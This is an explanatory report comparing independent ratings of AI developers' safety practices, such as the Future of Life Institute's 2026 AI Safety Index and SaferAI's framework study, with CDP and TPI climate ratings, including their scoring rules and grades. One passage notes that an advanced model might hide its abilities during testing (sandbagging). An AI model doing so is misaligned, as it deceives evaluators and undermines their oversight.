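# Independent ratings of AI developers' safety practices, compared with climate plan assessments

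## What safety raters do and why climate ratings are a model

In July 2026 a panel of seven outside experts graded nine AI developers on how responsibly they build and release their models. Anthropic received the highest overall grade in the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), a C+. OpenAI and Google DeepMind each received a C, Meta received a D+, and the Chinese companies Z.ai and Alibaba Cloud each received a D-. Elon Musk's xAI, China's DeepSeek and France's Mistral all received an F.

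The Index is a safety rating, in which people outside the AI companies compare how well those companies manage the dangers of their products and publish the results. The best-known AI safety ratings date only from 2024, but groups that assess companies' climate policies have done similar work since the early 2000s. They have already had to deal with vague promises, patchy data, annoyed companies and new laws that overlap with their questionnaires. AI raters can learn a good deal from their experience, though one large difference between the two fields limits how much.

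### How a rating differs from an audit, a model evaluation and regulation

A rater collects the information that outsiders can get about several companies and grades them all on the same set of indicators, the items on which a company earns or loses points. The published comparison is called a scorecard. Most of the evidence comes from company policies, research papers, the technical documents released with new models, news reports, and sometimes the companies' answers to a questionnaire.

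Suppose a developer says it checks every new model before release for the ability to help someone make a biological weapon. A rater compares what the company has published about those checks with what its competitors have published. An auditor inspects the company's internal records to see whether staff ran the checks, which version of the model they tested, and who approved the release. A model evaluator tests the model itself. A regulator can order the company to run the checks and penalise it if it does not.

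Ratings of a company's safety practices are easy to confuse with tests of its models. Chow (2024), in *Some Top AI Labs Have 'Very Weak' Risk Management, Study Finds*, reported the first ratings from the nonprofit SaferAI for TIME. The magazine corrected the article the same day, because SaferAI had assessed the companies' procedures for red teaming (attacking a model on purpose to find its flaws) but had not attacked any models itself. The 2026 grades can be misread in the same way. A C+ for Anthropic does not certify that any particular Anthropic model behaves safely in use. eWeek, in *No Major AI Lab Tops C+ in 2026 AI Safety Index*, advised readers to treat the Index as a guide to how vendors govern themselves and not as a ranking of products.

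The difference between a rating and an audit matters more. An auditor checks a company's claims against evidence, whereas the Future of Life Institute says that it cannot independently verify such claims and has to assume that companies' official reports are truthful. It calls this a significant limitation given the stakes.

Raters have no regulatory power, but they can affect a company's reputation. Some raters see even this role as a stopgap. Siméon Campos, SaferAI's founder, told Chow that the ratings fill a hole as long as governments do not carry out such assessments themselves.

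### Frameworks, plans, disclosure and safety-washing

AI raters read safety frameworks more closely than any other document. In a safety framework, a developer says how it will identify, assess and limit severe risks from its models. For example, it may say that once a model can give real help to someone trying to make a bioweapon, the company will not release the model until certain safeguards work. Companies use various names for these documents, such as "responsible scaling policy" and "preparedness framework". *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier AI Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) counted twelve companies that had published one since the AI Seoul Summit of 2024, where developers made voluntary safety commitments to governments.

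The climate counterpart is the transition plan, a company's published plan for cutting its greenhouse gas emissions and adapting its business to a low-carbon economy. A steelmaker's plan might give a date for replacing its coal-fired furnaces with electric ones, an estimate of the cost, and interim emissions targets.

Disclosure is a company's release of information about its own conduct, to the public or to whoever asked for it. For example, an AI developer might publish the results of its safety tests, or an airline might report how much fuel it burned. Disclosures vary in quality. Trellis' *Why CDP faces an uncertain future after 25 years of progress* retells a story from Paul Dickinson, a co-founder of the climate disclosure organisation CDP, about a large logistics company that claimed to have no emissions to report. When Dickinson asked whether it was sure, the company replied that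 it had none except those from its trucks and airplanes.

That company seems to have been confused. Other companies mislead, and when AI developers present a company or product as safer than its conduct warrants, this is called safety-washing. Scholl (2022), in *Safetywashing*, proposed the term by analogy with greenwashing, although some readers replied that they had heard it years earlier. Scholl's example of greenwashing was a two-acre butterfly preserve in southern California owned by the oil company Chevron. By Scholl's account, Chevron spent little on the butterflies and many millions on television advertisements about them. The AI example was a start-up that was training models to operate every piece of software in the world and advertised this as the "safest path to general intelligence".

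Scholl added that greenwashing often does some good. A hotel sign asking guests to reuse their towels probably saves a little water, whatever the hotel's motive, and some of the people who put it up may well care about the environment. This complicates rating AI companies, because a safety team or published policy can likewise be real and mildly useful but still give a false impression of the company's safety practices as a whole.

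### The raters

The **Future of Life Institute (FLI)** is a nonprofit, founded in 2014, that works to reduce large-scale risks from powerful technologies, especially AI. It published its first AI Safety Index in November 2024, covering six companies, and now publishes two editions a year. The Index is for policymakers and the public, and FLI says openly that it wants to create "reputational pressure to meet higher standards". FLI also campaigns, and Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* noted that it has long advocated aggressive action against catastrophic AI risk and that several members of its grading panel share its concerns. Readers should know this, though it does not make the grades wrong.

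SaferAI, Campos's organisation, is a French nonprofit that specialises in risk management. It released its first ratings in October 2024. Its staff take their standards largely from industries such as aviation and nuclear power, which have managed dangerous technology for decades. Stelling and colleagues, who did their study at SaferAI, say their intended readers are regulators, investors, businesses that build on AI models, campaigners, and the developers themselves, who can look up exactly where they fell short.

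**AI Lab Watch.** Zach Stein-Perlman launched this website in April 2024 and ran it alone. The launch announcement, *Introducing AI Lab Watch* (Stein-Perlman, 2024), described it as unincorporated, unfunded and "just me". The site set out what AI companies ought to do about safety and what they were doing, for readers who wanted the detail. When a rebuilt version went up a year later, Stein-Perlman (2025) admitted in *New scorecard evaluating AI companies on safety* to not feeling great about the numbers and described the site as mostly a collection of information. The last update came in September 2025.

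**CDP**, formerly the Carbon Disclosure Project, is a nonprofit that sends companies a questionnaire about their environmental impact and grades the answers. It began in 2001 to help investors understand and influence what companies were doing. It received 235 responses to its first request and, according to Trellis, more than 22,000 in 2025. Large companies now also pay to send the questionnaire to their suppliers, who can fill it in once for many customers.

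A group of asset owners, led by the Church of England's investment bodies and the Environment Agency Pension Fund, set up the Transition Pathway Initiative (TPI) in 2017. Researchers at the London School of Economics carry out its assessments. Its main users are pension funds and other long-term investors, who own shares in many industries and want to know which companies are preparing for a low-carbon economy.

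The two climate organisations therefore started with an audience that had money in the companies they assessed. The first audience for the AI scorecards was mainly lawmakers, journalists and people already worried about AI. The scorecards were not set up at investors' request, though investors may come to use them too.

### Why the comparison is worth making

Raters in both fields have to judge promises about the future. An oil company's 2050 target covers emissions that have not happened yet, and a safety framework covers models that the developer has not yet trained. The companies chose to make these promises, wrote the terms and can change them, as some AI developers already have. The Future of Life Institute reported in 2026 that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or voided pledges to pause unilaterally if they came near certain danger thresholds.

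Outsiders also know far less than the company does. *AI Washing and the Erosion of Digital Legitimacy* (2026) compares greenwashing with "AI washing", in which a business exaggerates its use of AI, and traces both to claims that are hard to verify from outside. Exaggerated claims about safety are probably harder to catch than exaggerated claims about AI use. A customer may notice that a product advertised as intelligent is not, but a missing safeguard against a rare disaster can go unnoticed until the disaster happens.

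Voluntary reporting can also lead to legal requirements. Some form of the emissions disclosure that CDP promoted is now mandatory, or soon will be, in more than 40 jurisdictions. Owen Hewlett of Gold Standard, which sets standards for carbon credits, told Trellis that it is much easier to legislate for something people already do voluntarily. Safety frameworks are also becoming mandatory, and faster. Stelling and colleagues explain that developers of the most capable models can show they comply with the European Union's AI Act by signing a code of practice that requires them to give regulators a framework. California's SB 53 requires large developers to publish one, with fines of up to $1 million each time a company violates its own framework. It is still unclear what would count as a violation, so raters who have learned to tell firm commitments from loose ones can help regulators as well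 as the public.

Climate ratings are a useful model mostly because they are older. CDP has 25 years of answers on file, and many of the target dates in early climate pledges have passed, so researchers can check whether companies with good grades later cut their emissions. AI ratings have a much shorter record. Stanford University's Foundation Model Transparency Index, which measures how open developers are about their models, first appeared in October 2023. AI Lab Watch, which predates the FLI and SaferAI ratings, started in April 2024.

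### What climate raters can count and AI raters cannot

Climate raters can use a physical quantity, tonnes of greenhouse gas emitted, and a tonne of carbon dioxide warms the planet by the same amount whichever company emits it. A rater who doubts a transition plan can check a few years later whether the company's emissions fell.

Companies calculate most of their emissions from records such as fuel bills and mileage, and the rules for the calculation are open to dispute. Most companies follow the GHG Protocol's accounting rules, and when it proposed changing how to count emissions from electricity, the resulting argument was sometimes heated, according to Trellis. Still, both sides agree on what they are trying to count.

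AI raters have no agreed equivalent. *Safetywashing*, a 2024 research paper by Ren, Basart and colleagues (not Scholl's essay of the same name), described the field of AI safety as "poorly defined and inconsistently measured". Measurement is still inadequate. The Future of Life Institute concedes that its evidence on present harms, which consists of standard tests and documented incidents, probably understates them. Many harms, such as self-harm after conversations with a chatbot or a growing concentration of power, are difficult to quantify or to attribute to one company.

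The severe risks that safety frameworks address are even harder to measure, because most of them have not yet produced any incidents to count. If no one has used a company's model to make a weapon, that may be because the safeguards are good or because no one capable of it has tried. Other dangerous industries improved by learning from their accidents. Stelling and colleagues doubt that AI developers can rely on this, since some of the possible harms are irreversible or global in scale. They also point out that an advanced model might hide its abilities during a test, which researchers call sandbagging. If that happens, even a direct measurement of the model could mislead.

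AI companies disagree about which practices are safe. Mistral releases its models as open weights, so anyone can download, run and modify them. After receiving its F, it told Axios that the Index penalises this approach, and that open models under independent scrutiny are a check on a handful of companies deciding behind closed doors what is safe for everyone else. Many safety researchers would answer that a company cannot recall a dangerous model once it has published the weights. No measurement comparable to tonnes of emissions can settle this disagreement. Climate raters argue with companies about targets and deadlines, but seldom about whether higher emissions are worse.

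An AI rater has to score indirect evidence of safety, such as written commitments, internal procedures and published test results. A company can improve all of these without making its models less dangerous, and a careful company that publishes little will score poorly. The climate record is most useful here because CDP and TPI also grade a lot of paperwork, but their paperwork can later be checked against emissions.

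Anyone who grades companies under these conditions has a series of choices to make. CDP and TPI faced them first, and the AI raters have since faced them again:

- what to score: the commitments a company makes, its actual practices, or the results;
- how much weight to give each indicator, and how to arrive at a grade that a second rater could reproduce;
- how to get information that companies do not publish;
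- how to tell whether a commitment is firm, and later whether the company kept it;
- whose money to accept, given that the companies under assessment are often the ones most willing to pay;
- what to do when companies respond to the rating itself, by changing their conduct, by changing only their documents, or by no longer answering.

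## How CDP and the Transition Pathway Initiative grade companies

CDP scores only companies' answers to its questionnaire, whereas TPI scores what they have already published. A company with a sound climate programme can therefore score poorly with CDP if it leaves questions blank, or with TPI if it doesn't publish the details.

TPI relies partly on CDP's work. Its analysts read the answers that companies make public through CDP, and CDP helped devise the method TPI uses to compare companies' emissions.

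### CDP's levels and thresholds

CDP says more than 540 financial institutions asked over 43,000 organisations to answer its questionnaire in 2026. Companies had until 16 September to respond, and CDP scheduled the grades for release in the week of 30 November. It scored nearly 20,000 companies in 2025, so it needs rules that many markers can apply quickly and consistently.

A company receives separate grades for climate change, forests and water security, depending on which of them it reports on. For each grade it has to climb four levels in order. CDP (2024) published these percentages for climate change in its *Full Corporate Scoring Introduction*:

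| Level | What CDP looks for | Share of the level's points, and grade |
|---|---|---|
| Disclosure | Complete answers | 1–49%: D-<br>50–79%: D |
| Awareness | A thorough assessment of how environmental issues bear on the business | 1–44%: C-<br>45–79%: C |
| Management | Evidence that the company is acting on its environmental impact | 1–44%: B-<br>45–79%: B |
| Leadership | Best practice in strategy and action | 1–79%: A-<br>80–100%: A |

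To move up a level, a company must both earn 80% of the points at its current level and meet the essential criteria, which are CDP's minimum requirements for a level. CDP uses the points thresholds to discourage companies from neglecting some areas while excelling in a few others. It kept both requirements in 2026.

CDP sets these percentages provisionally, reviews them during the scoring period and can change them until it releases the grades. It does this so that the spread of grades matches the progress companies as a whole have made. A company therefore cannot be certain of the pass mark when it submits its answers, and its grade may depend a little on how other companies did.

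### How CDP turns answers into points

Nearly every question carries Disclosure points, and many also carry points at higher levels. On a question about emissions targets, for example, a company might earn the Disclosure points by filling in every column of the table, but the Leadership points only if the target meets CDP's standard of best practice.

A company that answers "yes" to a question usually has to answer more follow-up questions than one that answers "no", so CDP divides the points each company earned by the points it could have earned. CDP does not penalise companies for skipping questions that do not apply to them.

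A blank answer earns zero points. For some key data, CDP also adds extra points to the denominator, so a blank answer lowers a company's score more than a weak one would. Suppose a company has 80 points out of 100 and leaves one more question blank. If the question is worth two points, the company's score falls to 80 out of 102, or 78.4%. If CDP treats the answer as key data and adds four points to the denominator instead of two, the score falls to 76.9%.

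CDP is more forgiving when a company lists several projects or targets, and often scores only the best one. This encourages disclosure, because companies don't lose marks for reporting weaker items. But a company with one good project and ten poor ones gets the same points on that question as a company with eleven good ones.

Some questions at the Management and Leadership levels require a written answer. "This is not relevant for our business" earns no points because it doesn't explain why. In CDP's model answer, a mining company explains that it uses municipal water only in its offices, and that the amount is tiny compared with what its mines take directly. When CDP asks for an example of an action, the company must also give dates, so that readers have some reason to believe it happened.

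At the two lower levels CDP simply adds up the points. At the two higher levels it groups questions into categories, such as governance and targets, and gives each category a weight that depends on the company's industry. The score for a level is the sum, over all categories, of:

category weight × (points earned in the category ÷ points available in the category)

### A company with enough points for an A

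Consider an invented cement maker that has passed the 80% threshold at Disclosure, Awareness and Management. Suppose that at Leadership its industry's weights are 40% for targets, 35% for emissions data and 25% for governance. The company earns 90%, 80% and 76% of the points in those categories, so its Leadership score is:

(0.40 × 90%) + (0.35 × 80%) + (0.25 × 76%) = 83%

That would otherwise be enough for an A, but CDP also wants an outside check on the company's emissions figures, which fall into three groups under the usual accounting rules. Scope 1 covers emissions from the company's own operations, such as its kilns. Scope 2 covers the energy it buys, and Scope 3 covers its supply chain and the use of its products. The cement maker gets an A- because it has paid an outside firm to verify Scopes 1 and 2 but no part of Scope 3. Since 2025, CDP has required outside verification of at least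 one Scope 3 category for any grade above an A-, according to Ciferi, an online glossary of reporting terms.

Missing a more basic requirement would lower the company's grade much further. If it missed an essential criterion for the Leadership level as a whole, it would stay at Management and receive a B. If it missed one for Awareness, it would receive a D, regardless of its work on targets.

In an ordinary points system, the company would lose a few marks for the missing verification and could make them up elsewhere. Essential criteria prevent this for requirements CDP considers indispensable. They also make the grade less informative, because a company with 83% of the Leadership points and one missing document gets the same A- as a company that barely reached Leadership with 5%. CDP gives each company a breakdown by category, but its public list shows only the overall grade for each theme.

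Before 2024, CDP applied essential criteria only to the A grade. That year it extended them to the Awareness, Management and Leadership levels for climate change, to set a consistent minimum at each level.

### Verification, quality checks and appeals

Neither CDP nor the firms that score its questionnaires verify individual companies' answers. CDP gives credit for outside verification, but companies arrange this themselves, and it covers emissions figures, not claims about strategy or board oversight. The requirements for verification documents have become stricter. According to CarbonStop, a carbon-management company, the documents must now include the scope of the check, the method, the verifier's name, the data covered and the standard used.

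AI raters could borrow this arrangement. The Future of Life Institute also has to take companies' reports on trust because it cannot audit them, but it could still withhold its top grade from companies without an outside audit.

CDP trains and accredits the firms that do the marking, which it calls scoring partners. Its own staff then check that different partners have applied the rules in the same way. Since many of these firms also sell advice to companies, CDP has rules about conflicts of interest:

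- A partner must tell CDP before it starts whether any of its clients, funders or competitors are among the companies it will score.
- If a partner helped a company to prepare or check its answers, a different partner must score that company.
- If a partner has some other working relationship with the company that could affect its judgement, CDP rechecks all or some of the scores.
- No one on the CDP team that writes the scoring rules may manage continuing relationships with companies.

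A company that thinks CDP has made a mistake can appeal its grade. A scoring oversight team reviews the appeal, and its decision is final. CDP may re-examine the whole questionnaire, including answers the company did not dispute, which should discourage companies from appealing merely on the chance of a better grade.

CDP keeps a grade off its public list while an appeal is open, so the list can change for months. When CDP announced the 2025 results, it counted 877 companies with at least one A. By June 2026, the count on its *Scores and A Lists* page had risen to 899. CDP does not explain the increase, though successful appeals could account for it. Because the count changes, it helps to include the date when quoting it.

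### What a CDP grade means

CDP tells companies that its overall score reflects the quality and maturity of their disclosure, not their absolute environmental performance. A large oil company can therefore get a better grade than a small software firm that emits almost nothing.

CDP's publicity is sometimes less careful. In the press release for its 2026 results, CDP (2026) praised the companies on its A List for leadership in "environmental transparency and performance". Someone who read only the press release could easily think an A describes how much a company pollutes.

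About 6% of the companies that CDP assessed in 2026 made its A List. Sustainability Online's *Small group of businesses taking the lead on environmental stewardship, says CDP* (2026) reports that 5% of companies received an A for climate change, 2% for water security and 0.3% for forests. Only 39 companies, including Danone, L'Oréal and LVMH, received an A in all three. A quarter of companies got a C or D for climate change. These percentages exclude companies that did not respond to CDP.

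### TPI's Management Quality levels

TPI publishes two results for each company. Management Quality rates how well the company governs and plans for climate risk, and Carbon Performance compares its emissions with an industry benchmark. TPI reports them separately partly because research has found no clear-cut relationship between good management and low emissions.

*TPI's methodology report* (Jahn, Ingham and Dietz, 2023) gives two reasons for using only public information. TPI wants companies to explain themselves better in public, and it wants to avoid appearing to favour companies that share information privately. For Management Quality, analysts at FTSE Russell, which compiles stock market indices, collect the evidence for their own ratings, and TPI's analysts check the data and apply TPI's rules.

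Version 5.0 of these rules has 23 indicators, each of which is a yes/no question, spread over six levels:

- Level 0: the company does not acknowledge climate change as a significant business issue. One question decides this.
- Level 1 (two questions): it recognises climate change as a risk or opportunity and has a policy on it.
- Level 2 (two questions): it has a target for cutting emissions and publishes its Scope 1 and 2 emissions.
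- Level 3 (seven questions, one of them only for certain industries): among other things, it has put a board member or committee in charge of climate policy and set a target with a number in it.
- Level 4 (six questions): among other things, it links executives' pay to climate performance and plans for different climate scenarios.
- Level 5 (five questions): it has a detailed transition plan, which includes a commitment to phase out investment in carbon-intensive assets or products.

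Several questions cover the same subject with increasing strictness. At Level 2, any emissions target earns a yes, even one without a number. At Level 3 the target needs a number, and at Level 4 it must run for more than five years. At Level 5 the company has to show roughly what share of the target each planned action will deliver. A steelmaker that says only that it will "reduce emissions" gets one yes of these four. To get all four, it would have to publish a target such as a 30% cut by 2035 and say, for example, that two-thirds of the cut will come from electric furnaces and a third from cleaner power.

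TPI moves a company up a level only if it has a yes on every question at its current level. A hypothetical company with a yes on every question except board oversight would score 22 out of 23 and stay at Level 3. TPI weights the questions equally, but a no on any one of them can keep a company from moving up, which makes the rule even stricter than CDP's.

The level names are easy to misread. A company enters Level 5, "Transition Planning and Implementation", once it has a yes on every question up to Level 4, even if it has met none of the Level 5 requirements. TPI gives five stars to companies that have met all the Level 5 requirements.

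Yes/no questions suit TPI because it wants users, including the companies, to see why a company passed or failed. The format has limited what TPI can ask. In version 5.0, TPI dropped an indicator on climate lobbying because assessing it would have required an exhaustive list of accepted climate organisations. One remaining question is whether a company has a policy of keeping its trade associations' positions consistent with its own. An analyst can check for such a policy in minutes. Finding out whether the associations' lobbying matches the company's positions would take far longer, and two analysts might well disagree about the result.

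TPI added Level 5 because many companies had adopted practices that once set the leaders apart. It tested the new rules on more than 500 companies before introducing them in 2023, and for a time it published results under both the old and new versions. The TPI Centre's *Methodology* page now presents version 5.0 as the main method, with the previous version still available. Changes like this can raise or lower a company's level even when its practices haven't changed, so a reader comparing two years' results needs to know which version TPI used for each.

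### How companies can comment on TPI's drafts

A second FTSE Russell analyst checks each company's data, and a more experienced analyst reviews the assessment for accuracy and consistency. Senior staff also look for unusual changes from year to year. FTSE Russell then sends the company its Management Quality assessment, and TPI sends the draft Carbon Performance assessment and the data behind it.

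TPI changes an assessment if it thinks the company's objection has merit, and otherwise publishes the original. It accepts only public evidence, so a company cannot support its objection with a confidential document unless it makes the document public, as TPI would prefer. If the company does so after the cut-off date, TPI can mention the new information on the company's profile until the next assessment.

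According to Jahn and colleagues, if a company takes legal action over its assessment, TPI withholds the result from its website but names the company as having challenged it. Readers can therefore see why the result is missing.

### How TPI calculates Carbon Performance

A large company usually emits more than a small one, so comparing their total emissions would mostly show which is bigger. TPI compares emissions intensity instead:

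emissions intensity = emissions ÷ output

For an electricity utility, this is tonnes of carbon dioxide equivalent per megawatt-hour (MWh) of electricity it generates. Carbon dioxide equivalent is a unit that puts all greenhouse gases on one scale.

Every company in an industry is compared with the same benchmark. CDP, the World Resources Institute and WWF created the method behind it, the Sectoral Decarbonisation Approach, in 2015. Researchers start with a global carbon budget, the total amount of carbon dioxide the world can emit while keeping warming below a chosen limit. An economic model divides the budget among industries and years, mostly by finding where cuts would cost least. Dividing an industry's share for each year by its expected output gives a path of falling emissions per unit of output. A company on that path is doing what the average company in its industry would need to do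 to keep the industry within its share.

Dietz, Budnevich Portales and colleagues (2024), in *Carbon Performance assessment of electricity utilities*, took their figures from the International Energy Agency (IEA). They use three global paths, in tonnes per MWh:

| Path | Warming by 2100 (50% chance of staying below) | 2022 | 2030 | 2040 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| National Pledges | 2.4°C | 0.460 | 0.303 | 0.184 |
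| Below 2°C | 1.7°C | 0.460 | 0.255 | 0.087 |
| 1.5°C | 1.4°C | 0.460 | 0.186 | 0 (rounded) |

Some utilities are easy to grade. Dietz and colleagues describe a "Company A" that emitted 0.58 tonnes per MWh in 2023 and has a target of 0.245 for 2030. If it meets the target, its emissions intensity that year will be just within the Below 2°C path but well above the 1.5°C path.

Their "Company B" takes more work, because it has promised to cut its total emissions and has no intensity target. It emitted 27.15 million tonnes in 2020 and aims to halve that by 2030. The calculation for 2030 runs as follows:

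1. Half of 27.15 million tonnes is about 13.6 million tonnes.
2. The company generated about 41.2 million MWh in 2023. TPI assumes that it will grow as fast as the electricity industry in its region, which the IEA expects to expand by 18.5% by 2030. That gives about 48.8 million MWh.
3. Dividing 13.6 million tonnes by 48.8 million MWh gives roughly 0.28 tonnes per MWh.

The result is better than the National Pledges figure of 0.303 but misses the Below 2°C figure of 0.255.

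The result depends heavily on the growth assumption in step 2. If Company B met its target but its output stayed flat, its intensity would be about 0.33, and it would miss even the National Pledges path. If its output grew by 40%, its intensity would be about 0.24, which is within the Below 2°C path. Company B would emit the same 13.6 million tonnes in every case. TPI acknowledges that companies' market shares are unlikely to stay constant, but sees no other assumption that would treat all companies consistently.

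A company's result also depends on the benchmark. Company B operates only in Central and South America, so TPI also compares it with a slower path for countries outside the OECD, a group of mostly rich economies. On the global benchmarks, Company B is "Not Aligned" in the short term, in line with National Pledges in the medium term and in line with Below 2°C in the long term. On the regional benchmarks, each result improves by one step, reaching 1.5°C in the long term, although the company's own figures are the same. TPI uses the slower path because developed countries are expected to cut emissions faster under the Paris Agreement. This is a judgement about fairness, and readers can see its effect because TPI publishes both sets of results.

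Carbon Performance therefore combines a company's reported emissions up to the present with its targets for the future, which TPI assumes it will meet exactly. A utility can improve its result by announcing a more ambitious target the day before the cut-off. TPI can correct for this only later, when the company reports its actual emissions.

Dietz and colleagues also acknowledge that the results are only as accurate as the companies' own figures, and that projections like the IEA's often turn out to be wrong. TPI updates its benchmarks as the IEA revises its models. It also leaves out companies whose figures it cannot interpret, such as those that report an intensity without explaining what it covers.

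The three assessments compare as follows:

| | CDP score | TPI Management Quality | TPI Carbon Performance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Evidence | The company's answers to CDP's questionnaire | Public information that FTSE Russell collects | Emissions, output and targets that the company has published |
| Scoring rule | Points threshold and essential criteria at each of four levels | A yes on every question at one level before moving to the next | Emissions per unit of output, set against benchmark paths |
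| Verification | CDP does not verify answers, but an A requires outside verification of some emissions | One question is whether the company has had its emissions verified or names the assurance standard it used | Analysts check that the figures are consistent but rely on the company's own reporting |
| Company review | Appeal after CDP issues the grade | Comments on the data and assessment, with changes only on public evidence | Comments on a draft before publication, with changes only on public evidence |

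## How the AI scorecards reach their grades

CDP and TPI make a company clear one level before it can reach the next. The main AI scorecards instead take averages or add up points, so a company can make up for a poor result in one area with better results elsewhere. In July 2026 Anthropic got a D+ for its plans to control far more capable AI and still received a C+ overall. Under a rule like TPI's, the D+ would have held back its overall rating however well it did on everything else.

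The scorecards differ mainly in who grades the developers and what the graders read. FLI gives a panel of experts a wide range of evidence and asks for letter grades. SaferAI's own researchers mark a single type of document, the safety framework, against a long checklist.

### What FLI's panel grades

FLI chooses companies mostly by how capable their models are. For the Summer 2026 edition, it consulted the 11 April rankings on Arena, a website that compares AI models. It also wanted at least one company each from North America, Europe and Asia. DeepSeek had no model in the top ten, but FLI kept it in for one more edition because of its continued investment.

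The Index has 37 indicators in six domains:

- **Risk Assessment (6 indicators):** the tests a company has run on its flagship models, for example for the ability to help with cyberattacks, and whether outsiders took part.
- **Current Harms (9):** results on standard safety tests, protections such as watermarks and user privacy, serious incidents, and military use.
- **Safety Frameworks (4):** how the company's framework deals with finding, analysing and limiting risks, and who is responsible for each.
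- **Existential Safety (4):** the company's strategy and research for controlling AI that matches or exceeds human abilities.
- **Governance & Accountability (4):** the company's legal structure and its treatment of whistleblowers.
- **Information Sharing (10):** what the company publishes about its models, which voluntary agreements it has joined, and how it behaves when lawmakers propose safety rules.

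The indicators on serious incidents and military use are new in this edition. FLI kept the other 35 from the previous edition so that readers can compare results over time.

One Information Sharing indicator is whether a company has endorsed a statement that FLI itself issued in October 2025. The statement calls for a ban on developing superintelligence until there is broad scientific consensus that it would be safe and controllable. A company that publishes a great deal but disagrees with FLI's policy can therefore lose credit for openness. This probably has little effect on its overall grade, because the indicator is one of ten in one of six domains.

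FLI also borrows from the other raters. SaferAI devised the structure of the Safety Frameworks domain and shared the evidence behind its own ratings, though FLI's panel decides the grades. For Existential Safety, FLI uses AI Lab Watch's records of each company's published safety research, and adds newer work and companies the site did not cover. If SaferAI misread a framework, the mistake could affect both scorecards, so agreement between them is weaker evidence than agreement between fully independent ratings.

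### From evidence to a letter grade

FLI's staff collected evidence up to 3 June 2026, including answers to a survey that five of the nine companies returned. They arranged it in grading sheets that list the facts about each company for each indicator.

One of the sheets given to reviewers covers risk tolerance, meaning how much harm a company considers unacceptable. OpenAI's framework defines severe harm as death or grave injury to thousands of people, or hundreds of billions of dollars in economic damage. For malicious use, xAI sets the threshold at more than a hundred deaths or over $1 billion in damage. Google DeepMind refers to "severe" harm without giving a number. The sheet also quotes American state laws that define a catastrophic risk as one involving more than fifty deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage. FLI supplies these legal definitions as context and does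 not tell reviewers how to grade against them. Reviewers have to decide for themselves whether xAI deserves credit for its lower threshold, and whether that makes up for weaknesses elsewhere in its framework.

The seven experts who graded the 2026 edition included Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at the University of California, Berkeley; Yi Zeng, who heads an AI safety institute in Beijing; and Sneha Revanur, the founder of the youth-led campaign group Encode. The procedure is as follows:

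1. Each reviewer grades the domains that fall within their expertise, giving every company one letter per domain. They do not have to grade the individual indicators, and can give some indicators more weight than others.
2. FLI turns the letters into numbers on the scale that American universities use. An A+ is worth 4.3, an A 4.0, an A- 3.7, a B+ 3.3, and so on down to 0 for an F.
3. The average of the reviewers' grades is the company's score for the domain.
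4. The average of the six domain scores is its overall score, which FLI converts back into a letter.

If three reviewers give a company a B, a C+ and a C for Governance & Accountability, its score for the domain is (3.0 + 2.3 + 2.0) ÷ 3 = 2.43, which FLI would publish as a C+.

The Future of Life Institute (FLI) required grades from at least three reviewers for each domain score in its previous edition. Its description of the 2026 method does not repeat that rule. FLI keeps individual grades confidential, so readers cannot tell whether a C means that every reviewer gave a C or that some gave a B and others a D.

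Each domain makes up a sixth of the overall score, although some have many more indicators than others. Existential Safety has four, for example, while Information Sharing has ten.

FLI treats the numbers on the scale as boundaries, so a company has to reach 2.7 to get a B-. MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East's *Anthropic Tops 2026 AI Safety Index* gives OpenAI's average for Risk Assessment as 2.54. That is closer to a B- than a C+, but FLI's scorecard shows a C+.

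Two companies narrowly missed a higher overall grade. Anthropic's 2.66 was 0.04 short of a B-, and OpenAI's 2.28 was 0.02 short of a C+. If four reviewers graded each domain, one of them raising a single grade from C to C+ would add 0.0125 to a company's overall score, so two such changes would have given OpenAI a C+. FLI's scorecard lists OpenAI's grade as a C, which fits the boundaries, but its results chapter lists a C+ next to the same 2.28. The numerical scores are therefore useful alongside the letter grades when comparing companies.

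FLI asks reviewers to grade against absolute standards, with no quota for high or failing grades. CDP, by contrast, can change its pass marks during scoring.

### The Summer 2026 scorecard

The Future of Life Institute published these grades in July 2026:

| Company | Risk Assessment | Current Harms | Safety Frameworks | Existential Safety | Governance & Accountability | Information Sharing | Overall (score) |
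|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | C+ | B- | B- | D+ | B | B+ | C+ (2.66) |
| OpenAI | C+ | C | C+ | D+ | C | B- | C (2.28) |
| Google DeepMind | C+ | C | C | D | C- | B- | C (2.01) |
| Meta | D+ | D- | C- | F | D+ | D+ | D+ (1.32) |
| Z.ai | F | C- | D- | F | F | D | D- (0.88) |
| Alibaba Cloud | F | C- | D- | F | D- | D | D- (0.87) |
| xAI | D- | F | D | F | F | D | F (0.65) |
| DeepSeek | F | D- | F | F | F | D- | F (0.47) |
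| Mistral | F | F | F | F | F | D- | F (0.33) |

Anthropic had the highest score in every domain except Risk Assessment. OpenAI led there because it tested for a broader set of dangers and worked with a wider range of outside testers. None of the nine developers had run human uplift trials on the flagship models FLI considered. These trials compare how well people do at a dangerous task with and without a model's help.

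The grades for Existential Safety are the lowest. FLI's reviewers found that even Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind had no explicit safety strategy for the most advanced AI. These companies scored higher than the rest only because they had published more relevant research and given more support to outside researchers. Their D+ and D grades are therefore mostly credit for research and do not show that their plans nearly work.

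Several of the other grades reflect the reviewers' freedom to set their own weights. Z.ai and Alibaba Cloud have not published a safety framework, but both got a D- in that domain because reviewers gave some credit for their safety teams and for a set of commitments they had signed. DeepSeek got an F, although it had signed the same commitments. Meta's whistleblowing policy was reasonable on paper, but reviewers marked the company down for enforcing an agreement that barred someone from criticising it. xAI got an F in Current Harms after reports that people had used its Grok chatbot to make sexual images of others, including minors.

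A fixed checklist might have missed some of this, but without one, an outsider can't work out from the evidence alone what grade a company should have received.

### How SaferAI marks a framework

SaferAI gives its reviewers much less freedom. Its study of December 2025 assessed twelve companies' frameworks, including those of Amazon, Microsoft, NVIDIA and the Emirati company G42, none of which FLI grades. Its 65 criteria fall into four dimensions, each worth a quarter of the total:

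- **Risk identification:** finding known and unknown dangers, and working out how each could lead to harm.
- **Risk analysis and evaluation:** deciding how much risk is acceptable, and choosing measurable signs that a model is approaching the limit.
- **Risk treatment:** preventing harm through security, safeguards and monitoring, and checking that these work.
- **Risk governance:** saying who makes decisions, who oversees them, and what the company tells outsiders.

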